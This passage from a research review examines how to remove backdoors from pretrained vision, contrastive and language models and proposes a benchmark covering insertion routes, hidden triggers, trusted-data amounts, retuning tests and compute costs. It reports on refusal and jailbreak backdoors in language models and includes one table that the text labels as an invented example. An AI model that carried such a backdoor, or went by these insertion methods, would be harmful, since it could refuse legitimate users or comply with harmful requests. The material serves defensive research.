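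min over g of Σ L(f(g(x_i)), y_i), with ‖g(x_i) − x_i‖ ≤ δ

Here f is the backdoored model, x_i is a trusted image with label y_i, L is the classification loss, and δ limits how much an image may change. In the experiments, g added a separate pattern to each image that changed no pixel value by more than 0.1, and the researchers adjusted the pattern over 100 steps. If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "truck" for a shrunken photograph of a truck, GIC alters the pixels slightly until the probability is close to 1. The defender then purifies the model with the altered images.

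GIC raised accuracy in every cell of the table, most of all for fine-tuning on external images. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 15.4% to 39.6%, which is a large gain, but the model was still badly damaged.

GIC can weaken backdoor removal because it reduces the errors on trusted images, and those errors push the weights away from the backdoor. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but the effect was small in practice. With FT-SAM and external images, for example, the ASR of BadNets rose from 0.8% to 1.3%.

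GIC could also make purification worse by drawing the trigger into the images it alters. For an image of the target class, adding something like the trigger is an easy way to raise the model's confidence in the correct label. The limit δ is meant to prevent this, and Wei and colleagues report that the altered images didn't resemble poisoned ones.

Their theorem doesn't rule it out, however. For a classifier with two classes, it compares the features φ of an altered image with those of a training image x′ that has the same predicted probability p:

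‖φ(g(x)) − φ(x′)‖² ≤ 4M² − (4/‖W‖²) (ln((1 − p)/p))²

M is the greatest length of any feature vector, and W is the last layer's weight vector. At p = 0.5, the logarithm is zero and the bound is 4M², which holds for any two feature vectors. The bound becomes tight only when the model is near its maximum confidence. The theorem also applies when x′ is poisoned, and a backdoored model is usually very confident about poisoned training images too.

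These experiments don't show how well GIC would work on a large model. With CLIP, a defender would have to use captions instead of labels, and text doesn't allow such small changes.

### What the substitutes still require

Public data work best for the trigger search. In *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), the suspect models were copies of CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, adapted to new tasks by prompt tuning. Any backdoor was in the small network that generates the prompts. The defender had 1,000 unlabeled photographs from the public Open Images dataset, none of which showed the classes under test. For each of 50 candidate classes, the defender searched for a faint pattern that made that class score highest on every photograph. This method correctly identified whether a model had a backdoor in 47 of 50 cases.

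Unrelated photographs were enough to reconstruct the trigger because these backdoors work on images of any kind, though the defender still had to list the possible target classes. Removing the backdoor also required labels, because Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on correctly labeled images containing the reconstructed trigger. This reduced the attack success rate to below 10% and changed accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

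Synthetic data require a generator that has no backdoor of its own and covers everything the model should keep. When Singh and colleagues used PAR on CLIP, synthetic data removed more of the backdoor than real image-text pairs did, but lowered ImageNet accuracy.

Other methods use extra models to reduce the need for data. OrthoPurify tolerates mismatched examples but needs the original public weights, and ProtoPurify needs many pairs of clean and backdoored models. *Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) combines parts of several models but still uses 20 to 50 clean examples per class to choose the best combination. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs to decide how much of the backdoor's weight change to subtract.

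Data-free methods such as CLP replace examples with an assumption about the weights. Lee and colleagues tested CLP on the ResNet-50 models trained on ImageNet, along with OTBR, which merges a pruned copy of the model with the original:

| Attack | Fine-pruning, 1% of the data | CLP, no data | OTBR, no data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0 / 70.2 | 0.0 / 74.2 | 99.3 / 60.5 |
| Blended | 99.5 / 71.1 | 87.9 / 66.5 | 99.1 / 71.6 |
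| ReFool | 48.5 / 69.9 | 87.2 / 67.8 | 98.4 / 54.3 |
| WaNet | 0.0 / 71.3 | 13.7 / 77.3 | 90.8 / 69.4 |

Each cell again gives ASR and clean accuracy. CLP largely removed the same two backdoors as fine-pruning without using any images, and it preserved accuracy better in both cases. OTBR removed none of the backdoors. The researchers used the best configuration for each method, which a defender without data could not find. Such a defender also could not measure the damage afterward.

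### When nobody outside knows the training data

Users of a foundation model often don't know what its training data looked like, whereas someone who downloads a CIFAR-10 classifier does. The developer may have kept the data private, or published only a list of web links, some of which now lead to different images or to none. Different people may also have fine-tuned the checkpoint in several rounds, each with their own data. Abad and colleagues recommend that defenses use new samples from the same distribution instead of the original training examples. This is more realistic for a traffic-sign classifier than for a model whose training distribution nobody outside the company can describe.

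A broad public dataset may be enough to purify a model that learned from similarly broad data. CLIP's training pairs came from the web, so captioned web images match them much more closely than shrunken ImageNet photographs match a CIFAR-10 network's training data. The CleanCLIP and PAR experiments support this, although both methods usually reduce accuracy somewhat. Public data are riskier for a model later adapted to medical scans, because they contain little that would preserve the new skill.

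The trusted data needed for purification depends as much on the user's plans as on the model's history. A user who wants only to classify Swedish traffic signs can purify the model with labeled photographs of signs and accept the loss of its other abilities. Someone who plans to republish the checkpoint for general use has to preserve abilities that other people will rely on, including some that no one has thought to test.

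## What a benchmark for pretrained checkpoints would have to test

Someone about to republish a purified checkpoint needs evidence that the purification method works on that kind of model with the data they have, and that the backdoor won't return after more training. No current benchmark provides all of this. Benchmarks for large models mostly cover attacks, and the few that test defenses leave out many of the conditions under which purification has failed.

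### What current suites have found about defenses

In *BackdoorLLM*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran more than 200 experiments with eight attacks on language models of up to 70 billion weights. They tested seven defenses on one of these models, the 7-billion-weight Llama-2-Chat, against two kinds of backdoor. A refusal backdoor makes the model turn down harmless requests, and a jailbreak backdoor makes it comply with harmful ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after five of the defenses, averaged over five attacks.

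| Defense | Refusal backdoor | Jailbreak backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Quantization (storing weights less precisely) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |

Only CleanGen had much effect on the jailbreak backdoor. It uses a second model to replace suspicious words while the first generates text, so the checkpoint stays backdoored. CROW changes the checkpoint by fine-tuning the model to keep its internal vectors consistent from layer to layer. Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning weakens a model's safety training, which would make harmful answers more likely.

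The starting figure of 84.2% for jailbreaking comes from the main attack results in *BackdoorLLM*. The paper's table of defenses gives 96.1%, but the five values behind that average are identical to those for a backdoor that misclassifies sentiment, so this looks like a copying error. The four weaker defenses seem to lower the attack success rate by 10 to 13 points if the starting figure is 96.1%, but they barely change it if the starting figure is 84.2%.

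TrojAI, a program of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tested defenses on models whose triggers the competing teams couldn't see. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that removing a backdoor completely without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem. The program's score, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack success rate (ASR) that a defense removes by the share of the model's normal ability that remains. For language models, TrojAI measures ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

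The best entry for language models had a fidelity of 0.52, although its average ASR was still 66%. Backdoored models with that ASR could have scored only about 0.34. The fidelity average must therefore include clean models, for which the formula sets the ASR part to 1. The leaderboard's figures fit a test set in which about 57% of the models had backdoors, with a starting ASR of about 80%. If so, an entry that did nothing would have scored about 0.43, only slightly below the winner.

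One method reached a fidelity of 0.97 on image classifiers, compared with 0.52 for simple weight pruning. But it screens inputs and corrects the network's activations during use, so it doesn't produce a clean checkpoint.

Two other suites are mainly about attacks. *ELBA-Bench* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 1,300 experiments with 12 attacks on 12 language models. Some attacks train an adapter, and others only manipulate the prompt, which leaves no backdoor in the weights to remove. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) covers 12 attacks on two vision-language models and acknowledges that it lacks robust support for studying removal. Both suites still expose measurement problems that would also affect tests of purification.

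### Choosing the checkpoints

Many comparisons of ResNets with transformers changed the architecture, the pretraining and the way the backdoor was inserted at the same time. To separate these causes, the organizers of a benchmark would have to train the models themselves. They should include vision transformers, contrastive encoders, language models and vision-language models, with two families of each type and two sizes per family, both trained on the same data. They should also run the same tests on a few ResNets as a control.

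Abad and colleagues recommend choosing varied models, datasets and attacks over adding more. A defender learns less from testing five kinds of patch trigger than from testing one patch, one image-wide trigger and one trigger that varies with the input. For text, the equivalents could be a rare string, a writing style and a topic.

Every backdoored checkpoint needs a clean twin that went through the same training without the poison. Experiments with such twins have shown that much of the accuracy lost in purification has nothing to do with the backdoor. *BackdoorVLM* instead uses the public model, before any fine-tuning, as its clean baseline. For Qwen2.5-VL, this baseline had a captioning score of 37.6, while the backdoored versions scored around 138 because fine-tuning had also taught them the expected style of caption. This comparison can't show whether the backdoor did any harm, but one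 with a twin fine-tuned on the clean captions could.

The benchmark should insert backdoors by four routes: poisoned pretraining, later fine-tuning of all weights, an adapter, and a direct weight edit. Where possible, the same trigger should produce the same output in each, so that the route is the main difference. Poisoned pretraining matters because it leaves no clean base model for methods such as OrthoPurify and ProtoPurify. Liu and colleagues omit this route because few attackers can reach a developer's pretraining data. That is reasonable for a study of common attacks, but someone who downloads a model can't rule out poisoned pretraining.

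TrojAI trained its smaller models from scratch whenever it could, but fine-tuned every language model to save computation. Reese and colleagues say that fine-tuning made backdoors much easier to detect, because a detector could compare a model's weights with the original ones. Purification methods that use the original weights have the same advantage.

The organizers also have to check that each backdoor works before anyone tries to remove it. In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch trigger meant to make LLaVA refuse requests had an ASR of zero when 1% of the training examples were poisoned, and 99.3% when 5% were. A defense tested on the first model would appear to have removed the backdoor completely even if it did nothing. BadEdit, which edits weights directly, gave Llama-3-8B an ASR of 60.7% on film reviews, but the same model also gave the attacker's label to 48.1% of reviews without a trigger. One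 solution is to include only backdoors with an ASR of at least 90% in the main results and report weaker ones separately.

### What the defender may know

The main test should hide the trigger, the attacker's target and how the backdoor was inserted from the defender. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), for example, addresses the removal of unknown backdoors from language models. Methods that need the trigger should be ranked separately. One is NEEDLE (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, 2026), which is designed for use after a detector has found the trigger. A defender who has seen the harmful output but doesn't know what caused it falls between these two cases. The benchmark should also state whether the defender had the base model's clean weights.

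The benchmark should test each method with several fixed amounts of trusted data, for example 64 examples (as in OrthoPurify), 1,000, and 100,000 (as in CleanCLIP). For each amount, the organizers should prepare one set from the model's own training distribution and another from mismatched public data, since results on small networks depended on both the amount and the source. The organizers control the training, so they can set aside matched data from the start, which outsiders can't do for most commercial models.

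Defense settings are harder to standardize. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) follows a common practice and runs CROW and CleanGen with their original code and settings. This is easy to reproduce, but default settings can fail badly on an unfamiliar dataset, and a real defender can't tune a method by measuring the attack success rate.

A fair compromise is to publish practice checkpoints with known triggers, give every method the same computing budget for tuning, and then freeze its settings. The organizers would then run it on hidden checkpoints with different triggers. TrojAI worked similarly. Teams submitted software in sealed containers, and the US standards agency NIST ran it on models the teams never saw. Teams could submit about every 12 hours, which let them improve their scores by trial and error. To check for overfitting, TrojAI kept another set of models in reserve,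 and a new benchmark should do the same.

The benchmark should also let attackers respond to the defenses. Abad and colleagues found that only about 58% of the papers they reviewed considered an attacker who knows the defense. After the first results, attackers could receive the full code of the best methods and a fixed budget to build new checkpoints, but they shouldn't get the defender's trusted examples or random seeds. The organizers should report results on these new checkpoints separately. They should also keep the simple attacks, because a defense that stops a difficult attack can fail against an easy one. In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, one defense left BadNets with an ASR of 93.8%.

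### Testing the model three times

The organizers should test each model right after purification, after ordinary training for a new task, and after a brief attempt to restore the backdoor. The last two tests should start from separate copies of the purified model so that one doesn't affect the other.

After purification, a benchmark would have to compare ASR with the rate of the same behavior on inputs that have no trigger. The backdoored Llama-2-Chat models in *BackdoorLLM* complied with 33% of harmful requests even without a trigger, so CleanGen, which left ASR at 42%, came closer to complete success than that figure suggests. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the untriggered rate separately, because a rise after purification means that the defense has introduced new bad behavior. For classification, it calculates ASR only on inputs that the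 model originally labels correctly and that don't already belong to the target class, which keeps ordinary mistakes out of the result.

Scoring jailbreaks takes more care. A common shortcut counts every answer without a phrase such as "I cannot" as a successful attack, so a purified model that writes nonsense would seem to have a perfectly working backdoor. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* therefore adds a classifier that judges whether the answer is harmful. The benchmark should also count how many triggered inputs get a good answer, as recovered accuracy does for images.

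The test should include incomplete and altered triggers, because an attacker may still be able to use a variation if purification disables only the exact trigger. In *ELBA-Bench*, a backdoor planted in Llama-2 by the CBA attack responded to 100% of real triggers in tweets and to 99% of false ones. Another attack, VPI, also responded to 100% of real triggers but to only 10.5% of false ones.

MMLU and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, measure only part of what a model can do. Kim and colleagues found that the backdoor direction in a language model overlapped with several directions that control whether it refuses harmful requests. Removing the backdoor direction alone made the model more harmful, which a benchmark that measured only attack success rate and general knowledge would have missed. NEEDLE avoids most of this damage by leaving four refusal directions unchanged.

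For language models, the benchmark should test knowledge, reasoning, code, several languages and refusal of harmful requests. It should also measure how far the model's word probabilities have shifted on ordinary prompts, as Kim and colleagues do, because this can reveal changes that the tasks miss. For contrastive encoders, it should test both classification and retrieval.

The organizers should also test the purified model after training it on a new task with clean data, as an ordinary user would. The new task may not include the attacker's original output, but the trigger can still cause other errors, as it did when a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs was retrained on Swedish ones. The test should therefore compare performance on the same inputs with and without the trigger, rather than count only the attacker's original output. It should also compare the purified model with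 its twin to see whether purification has made the model harder to adapt.

The benchmark can test whether a removed backdoor returns after further fine-tuning, a test that many purified small networks failed. Each type of model would be fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, at most ten of which contain the trigger. A clean twin, which never had the backdoor, must receive the same training, because the test shows that something of the old backdoor remained only if the purified model relearns it faster than the twin learns it.

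### How many trials are enough

Suppose a purified model gives the attacker's output in none of 300 independent triggered trials. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The result rules out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it doesn't show that the rate is zero. Ruling out rates above 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

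An attack success rate of 1% can still be dangerous if the attacker can try many times. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The trials also have to be independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten prompts give 300 answers, but those answers may be weak evidence of how the model would respond to an eleventh prompt. The organizers should use 300 different prompts and report repeated attempts at the same prompt separately.

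Jailbreak tests need larger samples, because even a clean model sometimes gives a harmful answer. If that happens about a third of the time, testing 300 prompts with the trigger and 300 without it measures the difference in harmful-answer rates only to within about 7.5 percentage points. Narrowing this to two points would take about 4,200 prompts in each group. Using the same requests in both groups should reduce the number needed.

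Testing more prompts can't make up for testing too few checkpoints. If a method succeeds on all of ten randomly chosen checkpoints, its true failure rate on checkpoints of that kind could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take 59 successes in a row. Purification results also vary from run to run, so Abad and colleagues recommend repeating each run and reporting the spread as well as the average. A security benchmark should also report the worst run, since a user may purify a model only once.

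### An example of a result

Here is an invented entry for one checkpoint, a language model with 4 billion weights and a backdoor acquired during pretraining. The defender had 1,000 mismatched examples and no clean base model. Purification took three hours on one graphics processor. Each cell gives the result for the backdoored model, then the result for its clean twin.

| Measurement | Before | After purification | After adaptation | After retuning |
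|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's output, 300 triggered prompts | 285 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 207 / 6 |
| Good answers, same prompts | 11 / 240 | 231 / 234 | 228 / 233 | 70 / 229 |
| General ability | 62.0% / 62.2% | 60.5% / 60.8% | 59.9% / 60.1% | 60.2% / 60.4% |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% / 96% | 84% / 95% | 82% / 93% | 83% / 94% |

Right after purification, this model would get near-perfect scores for defense effectiveness rate (0.97) and TrojAI fidelity (0.98). But after retuning, the backdoor returned in 69% of trials, compared with 2% for the twin. The two successes after adaptation are too few to show that the backdoor was returning on its own.

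General ability fell by about the same amount in both models, so most of that loss comes from the method. Refusals fell by 12 points in the backdoored model but by only one in its twin, which suggests that removing the backdoor damaged the model's safety training. A single score would hide this difference, so the benchmark should publish the whole entry and let users set their own limits.

### How the proposal compares with existing suites

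Wu and colleagues have done the most to make results reproducible. *BackdoorBench* now includes code for 20 attacks and 32 defenses, and users can download all the models from its evaluations. But many of the defenses need more than a finished checkpoint. The table compares the main suites with the proposed benchmark.

| Suite | Models | How the backdoor enters | Tests of defenses | Defenses also run on clean models? |
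|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench | Small convolutional networks and a vision transformer | Training on poisoned data or attacker-controlled training | 16 defenses in the published evaluation | Not in the main results |
| Recommendations of Abad and colleagues | Several families, on simple and complex datasets | Attacks that hide in inputs, features or weights | Repeated runs, running times, equal tuning and informed attackers | Yes |
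| BackdoorLLM | Language models, up to 70 billion weights | Adapters, weight edits, internal activations and prompts | Seven defenses on one model, against poisoned data only | No |
| ELBA-Bench | Open and closed language models | Adapters and prompts | None | No |
| BackdoorVLM | Two vision-language models | Fine-tuning | None | No |
| TrojAI | Image, text, malware and game-playing models, and language models of up to about 8 billion weights | Training from scratch, but only fine-tuning for language models | Hidden models and triggers | Yes |
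| Proposed benchmark | Four types of pretrained model, plus ResNets | Pretraining, fine-tuning, adapters and weight edits | Hidden triggers and fixed data, with new tests after adaptation and retuning | Yes |

TrojAI comes closest to the proposal in how it tests defenses, and *BackdoorLLM* covers much larger models. No existing evaluation routinely checks whether a backdoor returns after later training.

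### What it would cost

The experiments by Abad and colleagues give an idea of how much computing a benchmark would need. They took more than 170 days in total, or about 87 minutes per successful run, even though the models were small by current standards. Some ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 GB of memory, and others hit time limits of 10 or 24 hours. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study used up the annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer.

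One review found that only about 5% of the papers it covered reported running times. It recommends measuring every defense on the same hardware and comparing its running time with the undefended model's. The benchmark should also report peak memory and count a timeout as a failure instead of leaving it out of the average.

A full version would take 36,864 runs. Four types of model, two families, two sizes, four insertion routes and four triggers make 256 backdoored checkpoints. Each of eight defenses would run on every checkpoint, with three amounts of matched data and three of mismatched data, and three repeats. Even at 87 minutes per run, that is more than six years of computing, not counting the clean twins or the later tests.

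Pretraining adds to the compute a benchmark needs. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. A model with 4 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, like the largest in the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, would need about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. That would take about 70 days on one processor sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, and another 70 for the clean twin. It makes sense for one group to train these models and share the weights while keeping the triggers of the test models secret.

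With a limited budget, the organizers could use one contrastive encoder and one language model, two insertion routes (pretraining and fine-tuning) and three triggers. This gives 12 backdoored checkpoints, plus four clean twins. Testing four defenses on each checkpoint, once with 1,000 matched examples and once with 1,000 mismatched ones, would take 128 runs. Repeating a quarter of these twice more would bring the total to 192. If each run took a day, the total computing time would be close to that of the study by Abad and colleagues, excluding pretraining.

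The clean twins, hidden triggers and retuning test should stay even in this version. Retuning takes only a few passes over 1,000 examples, and without it a temporary success can look permanent. Poisoned pretraining takes a lot of compute, but dropping it would leave out the backdoors that a clean base model can't help remove. It would be better to test fewer attacks, poisoning rates and older defenses. Sixteen checkpoints are too few to give precise failure rates, so the benchmark should report results for each model, without an overall ranking.

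### Small models as a first screen

Testing on small models first can further reduce the computation needed by eliminating weak methods early. A method that can't remove a simple BadNets backdoor from a small network, or that ruins the network's clean twin, probably has a mistake in its code or a badly chosen setting. A small network can expose the problem in an hour, instead of a day on a large model. Researchers can also use small networks to change one factor at a time, such as the training objective, and to repeat a run often enough to measure how much its results vary.

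A screen that uses only ResNets could reject a method that works better on transformers. Neural Cleanse, for example, worked better on transformers against TrojanNN. The screen should therefore also include a small vision transformer, a small contrastive encoder and a language model with about a billion weights. This wouldn't require expensive hardware, since the tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* covered language models with 1 to 4 billion weights on two consumer graphics cards.

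Small models also have to learn the backdoor well enough to test its removal. In the pretraining experiments by Hu and colleagues, the smallest model learned the backdoor so weakly that a defense would have had little to remove. BadEdit, by contrast, works better on small models. The organizers should choose screening backdoors that work at the smaller size, and use lenient limits, such as an ASR below 20% and a loss of no more than ten points on the clean twin. A method that passes should move on to a test on a large model, but its small-model score shouldn't count toward the final result.
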